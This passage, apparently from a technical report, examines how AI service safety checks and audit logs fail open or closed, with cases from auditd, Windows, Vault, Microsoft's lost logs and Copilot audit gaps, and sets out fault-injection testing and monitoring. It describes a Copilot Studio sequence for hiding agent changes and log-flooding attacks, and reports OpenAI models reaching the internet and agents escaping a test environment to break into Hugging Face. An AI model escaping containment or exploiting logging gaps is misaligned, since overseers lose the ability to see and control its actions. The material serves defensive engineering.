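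Tenable's *Ensure system is disabled when audit logs are full* describes a stricter option that shuts the machine down, and argues that in high-security settings, detecting unauthorized access matters more than keeping the system available. ATO Pathways' *Configure auditd Disk Full Action when Disk Space Is Full* suggests switching to single-user mode so that an administrator can fix the problem, but makes an exception for systems that need to stay available.

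Windows can also be set to halt when it can't log security events, though this setting is off by default. Microsoft's *Audit* explains that two security certification schemes require an operating system to prevent events it can't log, and that Microsoft chose to meet this requirement by halting the computer. After a halt, only administrators can log in until one of them resets a registry value, according to Microsoft's *CrashOnAuditFail*.

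That recovery procedure would be slow for an AI service with 200 servers. If the servers share traffic evenly and have disks of the same size, their logs will fill at about the same time, and someone will then have to restore each machine.

Security guides give opposite advice about this Windows setting. Under the US Defense Department rule that STIG Viewer (2015) reproduces, administrators should turn it on unless availability is an overriding concern. A Center for Internet Security benchmark, which Tenable reproduces, recommends leaving it off, partly because an attacker could generate enough log entries to force a shutdown. The availability exception narrows the disagreement, since the operator of a public AI assistant could use it to justify leaving the setting off.

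The halt itself has also malfunctioned, both by failing to trigger and by triggering unnecessarily. Microsoft explains in a support article that Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2 computers with the setting turned on kept running when the disk was full, because Windows treated a full disk and a full log as separate events. In the same versions, according to another Microsoft support article, computers crashed when the log reached its maximum size, even though an administrator had set Windows to archive full logs automatically. An operator who tested only one way of filling the log could easily have missed either fault.

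### Vault's refusal to work unlogged

HashiCorp's Vault stores passwords, access keys and other secrets and gives them to authorized programs. It sends records of requests and responses to one or more audit devices, such as a file or a network connection. If any audit device is enabled, Vault completes a request only when at least one device has saved the log entry. If the only device is blocked, Vault stops responding. HashiCorp's *Audit Devices* argues that ignoring the blockage would open "an avenue for attack".

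This policy suits Vault because nearly every request is sensitive. Someone who obtains a password while the log is down still has it after the log recovers, and without a log entry the owner may not know which passwords to replace.

Under this policy, Vault can't run without its audit log, so log outages cause additional Vault outages. HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* gives a network outage as an example of a fault that can stop Vault. HashiCorp strongly recommends running several audit devices, but an investigator then has to combine their logs, because an entry may be in only one.

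There is good reason to apply Vault's rule when an AI agent fetches passwords or payment details, but much less when it answers a question about train times.

### Microsoft's lost logs in 2024

At about 23:00 UTC on 2 September 2024, some of the programs that collect logs on Microsoft's servers began to malfunction. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month* quotes the company's explanation. A fix for a different problem had introduced a bug that gradually stopped these programs from uploading their entries. They kept saving entries to a local store, but when it was full, new entries overwrote the oldest ones. Restarting a program made it upload whatever was still in its store, but the overwritten entries were permanently lost.

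Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September and introduced a partial workaround two weeks later, which consisted of restarting the programs or their servers periodically, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*. Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* lists different dates for each service, including these:

| Microsoft service | Incomplete records | Period in 2024 |
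|---|---|---|
| Entra, which handles logins | Sign-ins and account activity | 5 September to 3 October |
| Sentinel, which looks for attacks | Security alerts | 5 September to 3 October |
| Azure Logic Apps, which runs automated tasks | Platform logs | 8 to 20 September |
| Azure Trusted Signing, which signs software | Signing records | 8 to 27 September |
| Azure Virtual Desktop | Application logs | 14 to 29 September |

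Most of these gaps started well after the bug did. The local stores may explain part of the delay, because a service loses no entries until its store overflows. The fault also spread gradually, which could also explain the delay.

Customer-facing services stayed up throughout, according to the notice that Business Insider quotes. Halting Entra to protect its login records would have stopped people from logging in, which would have been worse for most customers than losing the records. However, customers lost evidence they might have needed to detect an intruder, and some may not have known it was missing. Microsoft said it had told everyone affected, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of at least two companies with missing data that had received no notice. Microsoft also lost money, because missing signing records led it to underbill customers.

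A rule to halt when the log fails might not have applied here. Each program had saved its entries locally, so software that checked only for a successful local write would have detected no failure. To catch this fault, an operator needs an alarm for entries still waiting to upload.

A second log can make it possible to repair a long gap in the first. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) reports nine months of incomplete sign-in data in Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps, a security monitoring product. The full data remained available through Entra, so customers could fill the gaps if they still had those records. A customer that deleted records after six months would have lost the first three months of data by the end of the nine months.

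### Copilot's missing entries

On 4 July 2025, while generating audit entries to test a new feature, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's files, sometimes read a file without properly recording the access in the audit log. He explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* that a user could cause this gap just by asking Copilot to summarize a file without linking to it. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential documents this way.

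Accounts of the gap differ. Korman describes an empty audit log, while heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an entry that lacked only the file's name. In each case, an investigator searching for everyone who had opened a particular file would have missed the access.

Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would be ready on 17 August and that it didn't plan to inform customers. Office 365 for IT Pros tested the fix with a similar request and found the file details in the record. It's unclear how long the gap lasted, but it was probably at least a year, because Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the problem a year earlier.

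A separate gap affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. In Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, the security company Datadog reports that four kinds of administrative action left no entry when its researchers tested them in August 2025. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have done the following without leaving a record of the changes:

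1. Remove the agent's login requirement.
2. Turn off the logging of its conversations.
3. Publish the altered agent.
4. Question it anonymously to extract internal data.

While researching a different attack, Datadog compared the log with Microsoft's list of the actions it should contain and found the gap. All four kinds of action appeared in the log when Datadog retested in October. By November, two had stopped appearing reliably, and they were still inconsistent in March 2026, when Microsoft said it couldn't reproduce the problem.

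Halting on a failed write would probably not have helped in these cases, because nothing in the published accounts suggests that a write failed. The software left out the information. An operator can reduce this risk by logging access where it happens. For example, the software that opens files could open each one only after recording its name, regardless of what the assistant later includes in its answer.

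### How long can a service keep going on a local store?

If the main log is unreachable, servers can store entries locally and upload them later, as Microsoft's did. Consider a service much larger than the hypothetical assistant in earlier sections. It handles 2,000 requests a second, each with an 8 KB log entry:

2,000 × 8 KB = 16 MB a second, or 57.6 GB an hour

With 500 GB of local storage, it can keep complete records for

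500 ÷ 57.6 ≈ 8.7 hours

A 20-minute interruption would use 19.2 GB, or less than 4% of the store. Halting the service for that long would turn away 2.4 million requests without preventing any loss of audit records. There is a case for halting only when the store is nearly full, and an alarm at 75% would give engineers about 2.2 hours to act before the store fills.

They could use that time to shorten the entries. If the service recorded only the time, user, model, tools and verdicts, an entry might take 0.5 KB instead of 8 KB. Switching after four hours would leave about 270 GB free, enough for another three days.

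The store also needs time to empty. If the connection to the main log can carry 24 MB a second, new entries use 16 MB of that and leave 8 MB for old ones. Uploading the backlog from a four-hour outage then takes eight hours, and a second outage during that time would start with a partly full store.

For the assistant with a million requests a day, the same 500 GB would last about two months, so storage would run out only if nobody noticed the fault for weeks. The larger service would start losing entries after 8.7 hours, which may be too little time to notice a fault. Microsoft took at least two days to detect its 2024 fault.

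Entries in a local store are also weaker evidence than entries in a separate log. An intruder who controls the server may be able to alter or delete the local entries, and a disk failure can destroy them.

### Stopping everything or stopping some actions

Suppose 1% of requests to the larger service lead to a consequential action, such as a payment, an outgoing e-mail or a deletion. Stopping the service completely would turn away 7.2 million requests an hour, while stopping only the consequential actions would turn away 72,000.

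The service may not have to stop the actions either if it reserves disk space for their log entries. The actions produce only 0.576 GB of entries an hour at 8 KB each, so 50 GB would hold about three and a half days of them. Reserving that much would cut the time before the remaining space fills up from 8.7 hours to about 7.9. When the remaining space runs out, the service can keep answering questions without a full record while still logging every action before carrying it out. It has to suspend the actions only if the reserved space fills up or the local disk fails as well.

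The operator has to define "consequential" more broadly here than for an action check, because reading a file can matter even though it changes nothing. The Copilot case concerned reading, and a hospital may have to prove who has seen a patient's record. An agent that reads such records should stop if it can't log the access. The same goes for a request to change an agent's login or logging settings, since the Copilot Studio example shows how someone could use those changes to hide later changes.

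Unlogged conversation also carries some risk, because the operator can't look for repeated abuse. That risk is easier to accept while the input and output checks work. If those checks are failing open too, the service should move to a degraded mode or stop, because it could otherwise let harmful content through without recording it.

Stopping the whole service makes sense if almost every request is consequential, as with Vault, or if someone seems to have disabled the log on purpose. Attackers did something similar when they cut Duo's connection to its server before logging in to other accounts. If only one agent's log has stopped, just after someone changed that agent's permissions, the operator can suspend that agent and leave the rest running.

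### Flooding the log

An attacker can try to fill a log deliberately, and the result depends on what the service does when it has no space left:

| When the log is full | What an attacker gains by flooding it |
|---|---|
| The service halts | An outage for everyone |
| The service stops logging | A period without records |
| New entries overwrite old ones | The loss of earlier evidence, possibly including the attacker's own entries |

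If the log stores full prompts, an attacker can flood it with fewer requests by sending long prompts. A prompt of 100,000 tokens takes up roughly 400 KB. Sending the larger service 100 of these a second would increase its requests by only 5% but raise its logging rate from 16 to 56 MB a second. A 500 GB store would then fill in about 2.5 hours.

Quotas on each account's log space slow down an attacker who tries to fill the log. Limiting the size of each entry does too, but an attacker could then put the harmful part of a prompt after the cutoff. If the log also kept a digital fingerprint of the whole text, an investigator who later obtained the prompt could confirm that it matched, although nobody could reconstruct the prompt from the fingerprint. Reserving space for records of actions also helps, because a flood of conversation can't use it up.

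### Privacy

A more complete log exposes more if it leaks. People tell assistants about illnesses, debts and suicidal thoughts, and an 8 KB entry can hold much of a conversation. Local stores spread that text across many servers. An operator can encrypt each entry with a key that lets the server write to the log but not read it, so someone who steals a disk can't read the conversations either.

Recording less is another option. Microsoft's main audit log for Copilot omits the text of prompts and answers for privacy and security reasons, according to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*. Investigators get the text through a separate tool. An entry with a user, a time and a file name can still show who opened a document, which the faulty Copilot entries did not.

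Even short log entries can create legal costs. Office 365 for IT Pros cites a warning from the law firm Redgrave that the other side in a lawsuit could demand a file if a record shows Copilot opened it, even briefly while searching for something else.

An operator could keep short entries for most conversations and full text only for consequential actions and flagged requests. This would protect more users' privacy, and a local store would take much longer to fill. But if a safety check has been failing open, the operator would have no text to rescreen for most of the requests the check missed.

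## How can an operator find out which way a system fails?

An operator can find out how the whole system fails by deliberately breaking the checks and seeing what reaches the user. Reading the configuration isn't enough, because a request usually passes through several pieces of software, each with its own default for handling failures. After the test, monitoring shows whether the system behaves the same way with live traffic.

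### Three layers, three defaults

Suppose a company's assistant uses a client library (ready-made code that sends requests and unpacks the replies) to call a gateway, which calls a model on Azure. The gateway screens prompts itself and leaves the screening of answers to Azure's filter. The company has set the gateway to fail closed. One afternoon, Azure's filter stops working:

1. The gateway's prompt check returns "allow", and the gateway forwards the prompt.
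2. The model writes an answer. Azure returns it unfiltered, with a success code and the error object described earlier.
3. The gateway sees the success code. Its fail-closed setting covers only the checks it runs itself, and those worked, so it passes the answer on.
4. The client library extracts the text and discards the rest of the response, including the error object.
5. The user reads an answer that no check has examined.

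Every layer followed its settings, but the system still failed open for answers. The gateway could have prevented this by screening answers itself or by rejecting any response that lacked the filter's results.

Conflicting defaults can also make a system that fails open appear to fail closed. If the gateway waits five seconds for a check before failing open, but the client library gives up after three, the user gets an error and the gateway may still forward the request two seconds later. If the service behind the gateway carries out actions, it could send an e-mail after the user has seen the error, and a second one if the user tries again.

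One gateway can have several defaults. According to *Guardrail Behavior*, AISIX guardrails that call an outside service have separate failure settings for prompts and answers, while the built-in keyword and personal-data guardrails use a single setting for both. Older versions ignored that setting on the built-in guardrails, so if an operator had set it to fail open, upgrading AISIX makes it take effect and the gateway starts letting through content it can't read.

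### Breaking the checks on purpose

An operator can find out by making the check fail on purpose, which engineers call fault injection. Each test needs two prompts, an ordinary question and one that the check would block if it were working. A good choice for the second is a harmless question containing an invented word that the operator has told the check to block. If the check doesn't accept custom rules, the operator can use mild text that the check reliably blocks and the main model would answer. An obviously harmful prompt is a poor choice because the main model may refuse it without the check, which makes a system that fails open look as if it fails closed.

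| Ordinary question | Marked question | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | Blocked | The fault had no effect, or a backup check took over |
| Answered | Answered | The system fails open |
| Error or refusal | Error or refusal | The system fails closed |

The operator then causes one fault at a time:

| Fault | How to cause it | Results the user might see |
|---|---|---|
| Cut connection | Block the check's address, first with an immediate rejection and then with silence | An answer, an error or an endless wait |
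| Late verdict | Hold the reply until just before the time limit, just after it, and for several minutes | A pause, or text that appears and then vanishes |
| Malformed output | Return an empty reply, half a JSON object, and a chatty sentence containing the word "safe" | An answer to the marked question, or an error on the ordinary one |
| Exhausted quota | Use a test account that allows only a few calls | Blocks that stop partway through a session, or sudden errors |
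| Missing template | Delete a test template in one region | Errors in one region and answers in another |
| Full log | Fill a small test disk, then separately fill the log to its maximum size | Normal service without records, or a halt that an administrator has to clear |

Operators can catch faults like the one behind the Mac outage by testing what happens when a service doesn't respond, as well as when it rejects requests. Filling the disk and the log in separate tests can catch faults like those in Windows.

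For each test, the operator should record what the user saw, how long it took, whether the model ran, whether any action went ahead and whether an alarm went off. Status codes can mislead. Azure returns a success code with an unfiltered answer, and AISIX returns one when it refuses a call made through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. AISIX reports that refusal as a tool result so that the agent can read it and adapt.

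An operator can't switch off a filter that runs inside Azure, but can replace Azure with a stand-in server that returns the sample response Microsoft publishes for a filter failure. This tests how the gateway and client library handle that response, but not whether Azure still sends it in that form. Microsoft's documentation has spelled the relevant field in two ways, so the test should cover both.

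Tests also have to use the live system's settings. AISIX has a monitor mode, in which guardrails record violations without blocking them. If a guardrail's outside service is unreachable, monitor mode lets the request through even when the guardrail is set to fail closed. An operator who tests such a guardrail in monitor mode and then switches to blocking will see different behavior in the next outage.

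Six faults at three layers make 18 tests. Running each test with both streamed and complete answers, and for a question, a file and an action, makes 108. At a minute each, an automated suite would finish in under two hours, so the operator could run it after every upgrade or settings change. A smaller trial on live traffic can catch differences between the test system and the real one. Suppose the operator made the check fail for 1% of requests to the hypothetical assistant, which receives 694 requests a minute. Over ten minutes, about 69 requests would be affected. At the usual rate of one harmful request in 1,000, there is roughly a 7% chance that at least one of them is harmful.

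### What to measure between tests

Four measures show how the checks are failing in normal use:

- The missing-verdict rate is the share of requests needing a verdict that didn't get one.
- The unscreened-request count is the number of requests the system served anyway.
- The time to detection runs from the first missing verdict to the moment someone starts investigating.
- The re-screening yield is the number of harmful items a later check finds among the unscreened requests.

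An operator can find the system's actual default by dividing the number of unscreened requests by the number of missing verdicts. The result is zero if the system always fails closed and one if it always fails open. A value in between means that some routes or layers fail differently from others.

The operator needs to count requests and verdicts in separate places, because the gateway's records can miss requests that bypass the check. Suppose 5% of the assistant's million daily requests take a route that never calls the check, and the check fails on 2% of the rest. The gateway fails closed, so it records 19,000 failures and no unscreened requests. But if the operator matches the requests that reached the model against the verdicts the check issued, they will find another 50,000 requests without a verdict. The missing-verdict rate is therefore 6.9%, not 2%, and the system served 72% of the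 requests with missing verdicts.

The labels on such counts need careful reading. AISIX, for example, records a "bypass" with a reason when it lets traffic through because a guardrail couldn't decide. But it labels a refusal caused by an outage "blocked", the same as a refusal of harmful content, so the operator has to filter by error type to tell them apart. A request can also be both bypassed and blocked. If the prompt check fails open and the answer check then refuses the model's answer, the user sees a refusal even though the provider has already received the unscreened prompt, which matters if the prompt contained confidential data.

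The bypass count omits some unscreened content, including file uploads and streamed answers that exceed AISIX's buffer when the operator has chosen to release such answers. An empty bypass field therefore doesn't prove that all content was screened.

### Why a falling block rate is ambiguous

Operators often watch how many requests a check blocks. A sudden drop may mean that the check has stopped working and the system is failing open, or that an attacker has given up, schools have closed for the summer, or a new version of the classifier raises fewer false alarms.

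If a system fails open, a partial failure may barely change the daily number of blocked requests. Suppose the assistant receives 1,000,000 requests a day, and its classifier catches 990 of the 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones, for a total of about 10,980 blocks. If the classifier loses 2% of its verdicts and the system fails open, blocks fall by about 220, which is probably less than the difference between a weekday and a weekend. If the system instead fails closed and counts outage refusals as blocks, the daily total nearly triples to about 30,760, which looks like an attack.

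The block rate can also fall to zero without a single missing verdict, as ShieldGemma's did on very long inputs.

### Synthetic test requests

A synthetic test request is a request with a known correct verdict that the operator sends to the live service on a schedule. The marked question from the fault tests works well. If the user-facing service answers it, some layer has failed open, regardless of the block rate. The operator should also send the ordinary question, because a service that refuses both has failed closed or is down.

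With one marked question a minute, the operator would discover a complete loss of the check within about a minute. A steady 2% loss takes longer to find. Each marked question then has a 2% chance of getting an answer, so the chance of at least one answer in an hour is

1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 70%

That is fast enough to catch a fault that would otherwise last for weeks, but the missing-verdict rate should reveal it sooner if the software counts correctly.

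Test requests may not represent real ones. If the check stores verdicts for repeated text, it may return a stored "block" while the classifier is down, so each test should include a few random words. A test account with its own quota won't reveal that ordinary users have exhausted theirs. Short typed questions also won't reveal truncation, which the operator can test for by putting the invented word at the end of a long document. A rule that blocks one word tests the connection but not the classifier's judgment, so some tests should use text that only the classifier would recognize.

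Sending both questions over all 20 routes every minute would add 57,600 requests a day, almost 6% of the assistant's traffic. Sending them every five minutes would add about 1.2%. When testing actions, the operator should send the test e-mail to a mailbox it owns.

### How quickly people respond

OpenAI monitors its models in training for agents that break rules, and has published some detection times. In September 2026, a model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. If the hypothetical assistant failed open for those 18 minutes, it would serve about 12,500 unscreened requests, a dozen of them harmful.

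OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July 2026, when its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the new safeguards alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI already knew what had happened, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar incidents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists simulated attacks and audits of current traffic as further tests. An operator of an assistant could similarly record the delays and errors from a real outage and replay them after each change.

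An unanswered alert is another kind of missing verdict, and OpenAI has a fail-closed rule for it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An activity might therefore continue for an hour before the pause. The rule applies only after an alert, so it offers no protection if the monitoring itself has stopped. OpenAI would need test events to discover that failure.

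### Checking the missed requests later

An operator that has kept the text of unscreened requests can run them through the check once it works again. This is too late to prevent harm, but it shows how much harmful content got through and whether someone was exploiting the fault.

In the earlier example, the assistant fails open on about 20,000 requests a day, including 20 harmful ones. Re-screening should find nearly all 20. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it will also flag about 200 harmless requests, so reviewers will have to read about 220 requests to find the harmful ones.

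The harmful share of unscreened requests matters as much as their total number. If the senders of 100 harmful requests knew how to make the classifier fail, the missing-verdict rate would barely change, but re-screening would find about 118 harmful requests instead of 20. The harmful share of unscreened requests would then be nearly six times the share in ordinary traffic. Re-screening works only if the second attempt returns a verdict. Input built to crash or stall the check will probably do so again, so the operator should send any request that fails twice to a different check or a person.

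Operators can also recheck requests that did get a verdict. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first screening layer for further review. A random sample is a weak way to find rare harm. Of the roughly 970,000 requests the hypothetical classifier passes each day, about ten are harmful. Rechecking 5% of them would take about 48,500 checks a day and find one harmful request every two days on average. Rechecking every unscreened request takes less than half as many checks and finds about 20 harmful requests a day, so it should come first.

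### What a safety case needs

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If the argument relies on a safety check, it also has to cover the times when the check returns nothing. Useful evidence would include:

- a list of every point that needs a verdict, with the default at each layer and the reason for it
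- the results of the fault tests, with the software versions and settings used
- the four measures from live traffic, including periods when the check was overloaded
- tests in which two protections fail together
- the changes that would make the earlier results out of date

The fourth item matters for any argument that relies on layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a system in which other layers help to prevent or limit harm if one fails. Breaking one layer at a time in tests won't show whether the layers share a login, a gateway or a cloud provider.

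If 300 tests produce no unscreened requests, the system probably fails open less than 1% of the time, because a system that failed open 1% of the time would pass all 300 tests only about 5% of the time. This assumes that the tests are independent samples of real conditions, and cutting the same connection 300 times is closer to running one test.

When several companies supply parts of a system, there may be no one responsible for providing evidence of how the whole system fails. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects developers to be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, but it excludes downstream companies that build products on those systems. In the three-layer example, the downstream company chose the gateway settings and the client library. A safety case for the model alone would not cover how those settings and that library interact with Azure's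 filter.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and offers initial guidelines. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, these include an alert that can call a person and automatically pause a run, and tamper-proof storage for records of what agents did. Such storage would also suit fault-test results, because nobody could quietly remove a failed test.

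The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, so they don't specify whether a deployed assistant should fail open or closed when a classifier times out. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and was evaluating safeguards as well as models at each stage of development.

Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. In Westover's view, auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments under commercial pressure, and companies could continue dangerous work with a stamp of approval. Westover also expects it to be hard to write an industry standard for what a safety case should contain.

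These objections apply less to failure behavior, which is a much narrower question than whether a model is safe. An outside auditor can disconnect a check, send the marked question and see whether an answer comes back. A standard could require companies to publish such results and justify each default without choosing the default for them, much as the US reactor rule lets a designer justify a different failure state. But a company could pass all these tests with a classifier that reliably returns the wrong verdict, so an auditor would have to test accuracy separately.
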